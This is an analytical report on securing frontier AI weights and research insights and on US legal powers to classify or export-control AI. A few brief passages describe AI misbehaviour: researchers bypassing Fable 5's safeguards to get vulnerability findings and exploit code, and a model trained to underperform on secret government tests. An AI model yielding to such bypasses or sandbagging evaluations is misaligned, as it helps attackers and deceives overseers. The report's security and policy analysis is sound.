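| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic measures such as password rules and two-step login | Very little |
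| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Access only through a restricted program | Formal compartments, logged transfers, no personal devices |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, with output limits built into the hardware | Separate encryption keys, shielded rooms, travel rules |
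| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No connection to any outside network | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers; security clearances |

Each level includes everything below it. A disloyal employee has far less money than a criminal gang, but RAND grouped them because stopping either takes similar effort.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and disagreed about the highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have authority to use the weights, but others considered this limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

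### Where companies stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap* placed the leading companies at roughly level 3 in mid-2026, with a few measures from level 4. Anthropic, for example, had begun to allow only approved programs to run. It also limited how fast data could leave its network, but it enforced the limit in the network, while level 4 requires enforcement in hardware.

Anthropic writes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness, including its defences against theft. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 safety policy recommends level 4 for the industry, with protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive. But Anthropic writes in the policy that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. If only one company adopted slow procedures, it would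 presumably lose ground to its rivals.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5, appeared in March 2026. It is meant to let companies reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and switch it on within six months of deciding to. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI advised on it. It is mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access, so it could afford to disconnect the model from the internet.

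Under the draft, the weights would be kept in isolated "enclaves", each inside a single building. Anything too large for an enclave's deliberately narrow connection would have to travel on encrypted disks. This might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, because the sites would have to exchange large updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that the updates could instead be carried between sites once a day.

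The standard also depends on things that companies can't simply buy. Current AI chips lack some necessary protections, and manufacturers need years to add them. Nobody has a reliable way to detect sabotage hidden in training data. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private employer's background checks can be good enough without government help.

### How people lose an idea

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for their report on insights. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed separately. The experts judged which attackers could use each route to an insight, and how well the proposed defences would stop them. The researchers converted the answers into scores, compared attack with defence, and adjusted the five levels where the defences looked too weak or needlessly strong. Almost all the experts specialised in some branch of security,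 and only one was consulted for expertise in AI research. The panel was therefore better able to judge how thieves work than how much the defences would slow a laboratory down.

The report names four properties that decide how hard an insight is to protect:

- its size and complexity;
- how many people need it for their work;
- where it exists, for example in code, in slides or only in someone's memory;
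- whether outsiders can infer it from the product.

An AI secret's value to a thief depends on how many kinds of model it improves and how soon rivals will discover it or stop needing it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that an insight's value does not track how easy it is to defend. For example, a system for running models on one company's unusual hardware might fill tens of thousands of lines of code and be worth little to anyone else, while the transformer's central mechanism is valuable but can be explained in a short conversation.

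The finding is the researchers' impression, and nobody has measured the correlation. It may be too optimistic, because a company will want many teams to use an insight that improves many kinds of model. The most valuable insights may therefore be the most widely known.

The report's 44 routes of loss fall into nine groups, which include hacking, stolen passwords, bribery, eavesdropping, burglary and tampering with supplies. Thirty-eight come from the earlier work on weights, and most of the six new ones exist because people can talk about an idea or read it on a screen. The experts thought that even amateurs could use several of the routes, because these depend on mistakes such as a badly configured server. Companies' own AI tools are a newer risk, since a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may show one team what another is supposed to keep from it.

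### Working at levels 4 and 5

Level 3 would feel familiar to employees of a defence contractor. At level 4, a researcher could work remotely only from a few approved offices. In the secure area she would have no Wi-Fi or personal phone, and guards could search her bag when she left. She could not open the most sensitive material alone or use a coding assistant that sends data to another company. She would need approval for foreign trips, and the company would review any paper or blog post that touched on her work. She would also have to report relationships that someone might exploit, and take compulsory holidays so that a stand-in could notice anything irregular.

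At level 5 she could not work on insights from home at all, or mention them outside approved rooms. She might have to live on the site. She would need a clearance from one country's government, which would exclude most foreign colleagues. Staff in the most sensitive compartments could belong to only one at a time, and might have to wait before moving to another.

Most experts with intelligence backgrounds considered measures such as shielded rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Neither side denied that levels 4 and 5 would greatly reduce productivity, but they disagreed about whether any company's insights were valuable enough to justify the loss. A company that waits until it is sure its insights are that valuable will be late, because special buildings, vetted staff and separate suppliers can take years to arrange.

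### One idea and one pipeline

Suppose a laboratory divides its work into compartments, as Groves divided the Manhattan Project, and its training team has two secrets. One is a three-line change to the training algorithm that cuts the compute needed for a given result by a third. The other is the 50,000-line pipeline for training the laboratory's largest models, which feeds in data, spreads the work over thousands of chips and recovers from crashes.

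Perhaps five people need to know the three-line change: the two who found it, two who add it to the code and one who checks that it works in large runs. Everyone else can use a compiled version, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. But any of the five could reveal the whole secret in a minute, as Fuchs could with implosion.

Perhaps 200 engineers work on the pipeline. Most need to know only one part and how it connects to the next, and about ten need to understand the whole. A disloyal engineer outside that group could copy a few thousand lines of code, which would be useful to a rival but far from complete. Compartments protect the pipeline better than they protect the three-line change, even though 40 times as many people work on the pipeline.

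The compartments slow research down when one team needs to know about another team's work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues trace a request for such information through an imaginary company, where a researcher who selects training data wants to know how a secret training recipe behaves with different kinds of data.

- With no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.
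- At level 2, her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary.
- At level 3, someone on the training team writes a summary that reveals none of the techniques. The company's software logs the transfer and raises an alert, because these two teams have never exchanged anything before.
- At level 4, two people must approve the transfer, and her copy contains a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.
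- At level 5, she does not even know who works on training. An administrator passes on her question, two researchers in another building write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a disk.

The report gives no waiting times, so the ones used here are assumed. Suppose an answer takes an hour by chat with no compartments, two working days at level 3 and five at level 5. A project that needs ten answers, each depending on the last, would spend ten hours waiting with no compartments, four weeks at level 3 and ten weeks at level 5. Ten weeks is between a third and three-fifths of a lead of four to seven months. The real loss would be smaller if researchers had other work to do while they waited, and larger if they never learned that another team had something worth asking about.

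Compartments can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions. If the data team doesn't know about the three-line change, it will test its data with the old algorithm, and the results may not hold for the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a set of well-known improvements reduced the compute needed to train a small language model. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold. If separate teams had each tested one improvement, multiplying their results would have overestimated the total reduction almost threefold. Avoiding this error requires someone to test the secrets together, and whoever does so becomes the best target for a spy because they know all of them.

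### Data recipes and skilled people

A finished training set is a large file, so a company can guard it much as it guards weights. The recipe for selecting and cleaning the data is far smaller, and rivals can collect or buy much of the same raw material.

Researchers disagree about how much a stolen data recipe would be worth. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in public training data. The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, makers of open datasets were drawing on the whole web and training a separate model to predict which text would be most useful. Patel and Han write that a naive reading of their result would credit better data with most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that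 data quality may explain most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious. They cite a comparison in which the training efficiency of most older public datasets differed by no more than a factor of three, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their newest dataset.

Data may matter as much as Patel and Han's result suggests, but their evidence comes from datasets that anyone can download. A company's private recipe gives it an advantage only to the extent that it is better than the public ones, and outsiders can't tell how much better it is.

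Protecting skill means keeping the people who have it, or at least limiting where they work next. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills that matter for frontier development. Wartime Los Alamos had 3,000 technical staff, near the bottom of that range, but the government isolated the lab for only about two years, and most of its physicists supported the project. Applying level 5 rules to 20,000 people would be a much larger undertaking, and many of them could find well-paid work elsewhere.

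### Could outsiders find the same ideas?

Even perfect security would achieve little if rivals could quickly make the same discoveries themselves. How easily they could do so depends partly on how much compute a discovery takes.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to train two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much computing power the inventors had used. About half of the innovations could have been developed with eight or fewer H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Scher points out that eight such chips are more than most consumers own, but too few to detect reliably by any method he knows of.

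The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. By Barnett's figures, a single H100 running at full speed could do them in about 11 hours. Other innovations need many chips at once, though not for long. The development of ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory needs among chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s but hardly any total computation.

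Barnett's estimate covers the experiments that the inventors published. It leaves out their failed attempts and much of the later work showing that the ideas still helped in large models. An outsider rediscovering a secret would have to run failed experiments too, whereas a thief who learns which idea worked could skip them. Barnett also had to leave out whatever closed companies have not published.

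In Barnett's data, the hardware used for an innovation also roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. That would rule out most hobbyists and many universities, but it is still far less than companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

Gundlach and colleagues give a stronger reason to think that small groups would struggle. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, which is the basis for the figure that the compute needed for training halves every eight months. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the total was still below a hundredfold after adding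 estimates from other papers.

They attribute most of the remainder to two changes that help large models much more than small ones. The larger was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute gives a 352-fold reduction for an early form of the transformer. The other change was a new rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, which reduced the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7.

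Together the two changes gave a gain of about 1,300-fold, out of the 3,360-fold gain that the study could account for. Because gains multiply, we compare them by their logarithms, and on that scale the two changes explain about 88 percent of the accounted-for gain (log(1,300)/log(3,360) ≈ 0.88). Based on the study's growth rates, a tenfold increase in compute makes the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM about 2.2 times as large.

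The extrapolation is the weak point because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, tens of thousands of times fewer than today's largest models. A small error in the measured trend would greatly change the result for 2023. The study also ran no experiments on data quality.

Barnett seems to disagree with Gundlach and colleagues, but the transformer fits both accounts. Its inventors needed only eight chips, all older and slower than the H100. Even small tests showed that it was better, but they could not show how valuable it would become. The rule for dividing compute was harder to find with little hardware, because the old and new rules gave similar results in small runs. Some ideas may even make small models worse, so a researcher with eight chips would discard them. Conversely, Scher cites practitioners who have seen many ideas succeed in small experiments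 and then disappoint in large ones.

A small group is therefore least likely to rediscover secrets whose benefits appear only at large scale. Keeping these secret is less effective against another frontier company or a well-funded state, which can run the same large experiments.

Researchers may also have found methods suited to large scale because they were looking for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers favoured such methods because their compute was growing. Researchers who expected to stay short of chips might look for different methods, and Barnett makes a similar point about scarcity encouraging creativity.

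Rivals also don't have to rediscover everything. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier. If companies keep some of their improvements private, this would slow the catch-up, perhaps substantially, but in the model it continues in the long run as long as the field makes some shared progress.

### Compute as the last barrier

The results of Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that stolen ideas are of little use without chips. They estimate that all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might make training a very small model only 20 times more efficient, compared with thousands of times at the frontier. A small group that obtained every secret of a leading company still could not build a comparable model.

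The three-line change from the imaginary laboratory would be worth most to a thief who already has many chips. It cuts the compute needed for a given result by a third, which is equivalent to having 50 percent more chips. A university group with eight chips would gain the equivalent of four. A rival company with 100,000 chips would gain the equivalent of 50,000, without having to buy them or find the electricity to run them. Lack of compute is therefore a weak barrier against a state that can mount a level 5 operation and owns large data centres, although it is a strong one against thieves who could do little with the secret.

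For the same reason, export controls on chips can help protect ideas, though probably not by stopping rivals from having them. Barnett thinks countries under American controls already have enough hardware to keep inventing. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because researchers would find fewer of the ideas that work only at scale and gain less from the ones they had. If both are right, a country short of chips will keep producing and stealing good small ideas, and will fall behind mainly in turning them into frontier models.

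## Could the US government lawfully classify private AI research?

A company can impose most of these security measures through its employment contracts. A government that wanted to keep AI knowledge secret would also have to restrain people who never agreed to secrecy, such as a professor who finds a better training method and wants to post it on arXiv. The US government can claim that power over nuclear weapons data under the Atomic Energy Act, perhaps including data that AI models contain or produce. No comparable law covers AI research itself, although the Commerce Department used export-control law in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

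### Nuclear data inside AI models

The definition of Restricted Data makes no exception for data that a machine produces. Zhang and Henderson therefore argue that a model that gives a user instructions for a nuclear bomb may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the instructions come entirely from public sources. They rely on the *Progressive* case, in which the government treated a new combination of known facts as secret.

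Zhang and Henderson distinguish between open and closed models. If anyone can retrieve weapons data from an open-weight model, its weights may have been born secret when training encoded the data in them. The developer of a closed model can filter what reaches users, so perhaps only the model's outputs would be secret. Zhang and Henderson also suggest that only the weights responsible for the nuclear information might be secret, but developers have no reliable way to identify those weights among billions of others.

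The distinction is practical, but it fits the statute poorly. The Act defines Restricted Data by its content, and a weights file has the same content with or without a filter. Filters can also fail, and someone who stole the file could avoid them entirely. But if a closed model's weights were Restricted Data, its developer might break the law by sharing the file with its own engineers, few of whom have nuclear clearances.

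The Department of Energy's procedure is another obstacle. Under its 1998 regulation, classifying a private company's model weights would presumably have required a written decision from the secretary or deputy secretary, as classifying SILEX did.

A conviction would also depend on the developer's state of mind. Few developers intend harm, but the Act also covers those with "reason to believe" that someone would use the data harmfully. Zhang and Henderson think this test may be easier to meet than it looks, because Judge Warren largely inferred it from the danger of the information. A developer that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models, as Anthropic did in October 2024, would find it hard to argue that it was unaware of them. But Warren was ruling on a preliminary injunction, and a jury would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The argument also gives developers a reason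 not to disclose the risks they find.

Developers have trouble testing for nuclear secrets because their staff don't know which details are secret, and an official who corrects a model's wrong answer reveals the right one. Anthropic has handled this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the weapons stockpile. The agency's specialists began testing Claude models in 2024. They also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that was safe to share, which the company used to build a classifier that automatically flags suspicious conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests.

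Zhang and Henderson observe that private talks with officials may work for a handful of large companies but not for the smaller developers who will reach the same level later. They want the government to publish thresholds and guidance. They also propose testing open models for embedded nuclear data, and testing AI systems that might reconstruct weapons secrets through their own research.

Federal law may also prevent states from acting. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB-1047, which would have made developers liable for mass deaths caused with nuclear and other weapons that their models helped create. The governor vetoed it. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act might have overridden the nuclear part anyway, because the Act has no clause preserving state law on the subject.

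Even the broadest reading of the Act would do little to hide how developers build AI. A training method that makes a model better at physics is not data about the design of atomic weapons, even if the finished model could help design them.

### What a born-secret rule for AI would need

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether the government could classify AI research as it does nuclear research. They favour strong restrictions on dangerous AI, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, so the legal obstacles they list do not come from opponents of the policy.

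Congress would probably have to pass a new law before the government could classify private AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could decide a question of major economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear statutes. Controlling AI research would almost certainly count as a major question, and no agency has a clear mandate for it.

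The Defense Production Act of 1950 may be the best existing law for classifying private AI research, but it is still a poor basis for forbidding someone to publish, because its purpose is to secure supplies for the country's defence. It lets the president put defence contracts first, allocate scarce materials and demand information from companies. President Biden invoked it in his 2023 order on AI, and Mark and Scher think the government could perhaps use it to make cloud companies serve approved customers first.

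Even with a new law, ordinary rule-making would be slow. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review an important rule before the agency proposes it and another 90 before it becomes final. The public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment in between. Together these steps can take about eight months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments. Rivals have recently matched several frontier models in less time. New discoveries would fall under a born-secret rule automatically, but the agency would still have to update its definitions as methods changed. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from most of the usual rule-making steps.

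### The Pentagon Papers standard

A statute would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher point out that stamping a paper "secret" restrains people only when the government enforces the label, for example by asking a court to stop publication.

The leading case is *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers six to three, about two and a half weeks after the first article appeared. In a joint opinion a few paragraphs long, the Court held that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint, and each of the nine justices also wrote a separate opinion.

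The test that Mark and Scher apply comes from one of those separate opinions. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, would have allowed an injunction only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher present this as the court's own rule, which makes it look more settled than it is. Of the other justices in the majority, Hugo Black and William Douglas rejected such injunctions almost entirely, and Thurgood Marshall relied mainly on the fact that Congress had not given the president the power to seek one. A new statute could remove Marshall's objection, so a government with clear statutory authority would start from a better position than the government had in 1971.

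The government would still have trouble meeting Stewart's test. Suppose a researcher wants to publish a method that cuts the cost of training by a third. To cause a disaster, someone would have to read the paper, combine the method with many others, train a dangerous model and use it successfully. The damage would be neither direct nor immediate. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power as Hiroshima had demonstrated the bomb's, and that no clear precedent allowed a prior restraint for a speculative risk, however large. The government would have a better case against a paper that explained how to break into a particular power grid, because the harm could follow within hours.

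Rivals' rapid progress in AI would further weaken the government's case. Warren blocked an article because it might have saved another country years of work on a hydrogen bomb. If a Chinese company is likely to find the same training method within six months, an injunction can prevent at most six months of harm.

A law that only punished researchers after publication would not be a prior restraint. A court would still ask whether it was narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, the usual test for laws that restrict speech because of its subject. The government sometimes passes this test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that they were about to attack. Mark and Scher cite the case to support licensing AI models. It would help a secrecy law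 less, because the ban covered only work done for those groups or under their direction, whereas a scientist who posts a paper addresses everybody. Prosecutors could also act only after the research had become public.

Defining what is secret may be the hardest part of writing such a law. Restricted Data is tied to one kind of weapon and a few materials, yet people have argued about its limits for eighty years. The same AI methods can improve a translation program or a hacking tool. A rule covering every method of making training more efficient would apply to many university papers, since about half of the innovations Barnett studied needed no more than eight chips. If the rule covered only methods for "dangerous" models, authors would not know whether it applied to their work, because the same improvement can be used in any model.

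### Is code speech?

Much AI research takes the form of software, and American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the early 1990s. Officials told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it, so he sued. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed, two to one, and struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no quick route to a judge.

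The *Bernstein* panel ruled narrowly, writing that much software was not expressive. The full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The opinion therefore binds no court today, though courts may still find its reasoning persuasive. Because the panel objected mainly to the licensing procedure, a law with clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt review by a judge might meet its objections.

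Later courts have given code some protection while letting the government regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order that stopped a website from posting it. The government can therefore win a case about code even if the judge accepts that code can be speech.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI models but not the weights. People write, read and discuss training code, but they don't discuss a trillion weights individually. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. They say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but the court's panel in *Bernstein* expressly left that question open.

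Their other argument, that people can't read weights, is also weaker than it looks. Nobody can read the numbers in a digital photograph either, yet the First Amendment protects photographs. A better reason for treating weights differently is that a photograph shows something its maker chose to show, while weights mainly make a machine work. That reason is less convincing when a university laboratory publishes weights so that other scientists can check its results or study how the model functions. Bernstein won partly because cryptographers used source code to explain ideas to one another, and some AI researchers could make a similar argument about weights.

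If Mark and Scher are nevertheless roughly right, the government would have the most legal power over model weights, which are already the easiest part of AI to guard, and the least over short ideas.

They also expect courts to view a requirement to get a licence before releasing a model more favourably than a ban on publishing research. Courts accept some licensing schemes for speech if the criteria are clear, decisions come quickly, applicants can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. A scheme that tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would resemble the approval of a new drug or aircraft more than the censorship of a newspaper.

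### Tools that already exist

The government can avoid most of these problems by getting people to agree to secrecy. If it funds or controls AI research, it can classify the results under the ordinary rules, and anyone who wants access must get a clearance and sign an agreement. Courts enforce such agreements strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court gave the government all the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had not submitted it for review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained any secrets. A company could also accept a secrecy contract in return for computing power or government data, much as centrifuge companies accepted one in the 1960s. But these agreements don't bind a competitor who makes the same discovery independently.

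Patent secrecy orders can bind inventors who never agreed to secrecy. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defence agencies review patent applications, and the Patent Office must order an invention kept secret if an agency finds that publishing it might harm national security. An inventor who discloses it anyway risks two years in prison. The orders last a year, but agencies can keep renewing them. In 2017 there were 5,784 in force. Most concern work that the government paid for, and historically only about twelve a year have gone to private inventors with no government connection.

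Patent secrecy orders would cover few of the best AI methods, because they apply only when someone seeks a patent. A patent normally requires the inventor to eventually describe the invention publicly, so companies that want to hide a training method from rivals usually keep it as a trade secret instead. Academics often post their papers before anyone considers a patent, and a secrecy order can't make a paper secret again after people have read it.

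Export controls cover technology as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to send controlled technology abroad or to release it to a foreigner inside the United States. The rules call the second a "deemed export". A company that shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in California has, in law, exported it to China.

These controls generally do not cover technology or software that its owner has made available to the public without restrictions. They also exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, provided that the researchers have not accepted limits on publication. Export law can therefore stop a company from giving its secret training code to a foreign employee, but generally not from publishing the code. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025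 likewise controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but not weights that a developer had published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

The main policy on government-funded research is President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) of 1985. Under NSDD-189, fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and an agency that needs to control it should classify it. The directive discourages intermediate categories, such as unclassified research that its authors may not discuss with foreigners. It gives AI researchers limited protection because a president can revoke it, Congress can override it, and it does not cover research that companies keep private for commercial reasons.

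### A classified test

The Trump administration's executive order of 2 June 2026 classified the government's tests of AI models but not AI research. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026) directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

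The scheme is voluntary. That part of the order does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or publishing a model, so a developer that refuses to take part does not violate it.

Officials have a reason to keep the tests secret. A developer who had seen the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and the questions might reveal methods of attack. But outsiders can't judge a secret threshold. RUSI contrasts the order with the European Union's AI Act, which gives officials a published legal basis for demanding access to models. In August, Semafor reported that the White House had discussed its evaluation framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. Semafor's columnist thought there was little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify that a model is safe.

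### The Fable 5 directive

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could also use compulsion. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected security partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them.

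On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

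The two sides disagreed about the danger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, describing the flaw as enabling "the operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is correct, the government was denying foreigners something that Moonshot already offered them.

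Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly because the order also applied to Canadians.

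It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if those users did not receive the software or its source code. A Fable 5 customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked that power.

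Commerce's best reply may be that foreign customers could distil Fable 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the deemed-export rules exclude ordinary software's object code, even though engineers can sometimes use it to reconstruct something like the source code. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that individual answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack tool. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including answers unrelated to cyberattacks, such as those about cooking.

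The essay in Harvard Law Review also suggests that Fable 5 might not have been subject to control because it was already widely available. That conflicts with the stronger argument about remote access, because if customers never received the software, Anthropic had not published it.

The order would have been easier to defend legally if it had covered only the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the best fit for export law. Such an order would not have affected ordinary customers, since the weights never leave servers under Anthropic's control, but it would have affected foreign employees who work on the weights directly. It could in effect impose a nationality test on an AI laboratory's staff overnight, without classifying anything or asking Congress. It would also shut out some of the people best able to repair the model.

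On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Three days later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

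The government lifted the controls as a result of negotiations with Anthropic. Lutnick explained that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove 2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious flaws, and computing power for government research.

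Mark and Scher had argued that existing law gave no agency the power to restrict access to models. Commerce's legal theory was weak, so the directive does not prove them wrong, but it shows how much an agency can achieve before a court decides. Anthropic obeyed within hours and made concessions within three weeks. A company that needs the government's goodwill may give way even when it would probably win in court. A professor with a paper to post has less to lose commercially and could publish it before any government letter arrived.

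In November the Commerce Department took a more conventional approach to controlling remote access, announcing a rule aimed at foreign companies that use American AI chips through data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026). The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). This is easier to defend than the June directive because the chips are physical goods that Commerce already controls. The rule limits who can use the hardware but leaves researchers free to publish their methods.

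## What happened when the state restricted code-breaking research?

The US government has tried to restrict cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, through secrecy orders, export licences and informal requests. Of all the subjects that states have tried to keep secret, cryptography is the most like AI research. It requires no material such as plutonium, and a new cipher or a method of attacking one may fit on a few pages. Until the 1970s, most people who did advanced work in cryptography were employed by intelligence agencies. In the United States, they worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones.

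### Public-key cryptography, invented twice

Two people who wanted to exchange secret messages used to need a shared key, so one had to send it to the other safely beforehand. In public-key cryptography, the receiver makes a matching pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can then use the public key to lock a message that only the private key can unlock.

The best-known version relies on prime numbers. Suppose the receiver multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes the product, 33, along with the number 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver, whose private number is 7, raises 31 to the seventh power and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private number, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

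James Ellis, who worked for the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, showed in a secret report of January 1970 that such a system was possible in principle. GCHQ's mathematicians could not find a practical one until November 1973, when Clifford Cocks, a recent recruit, took about half an hour to think of using primes. The rules forbade him to write anything down about his work at home, so he had to remember the idea until the next day. His colleague Malcolm Williamson then found a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that others could overhear.

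American academics soon found the same things without knowing about the British work.

| Idea | At GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret messages without a shared secret key | Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, November 1976 | Almost 7 years |
| A practical system using primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman (RSA), April 1977 | About 3½ years |
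| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About 2 years |

In 1974, Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had also thought of a way to agree on a key, though it was less efficient. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

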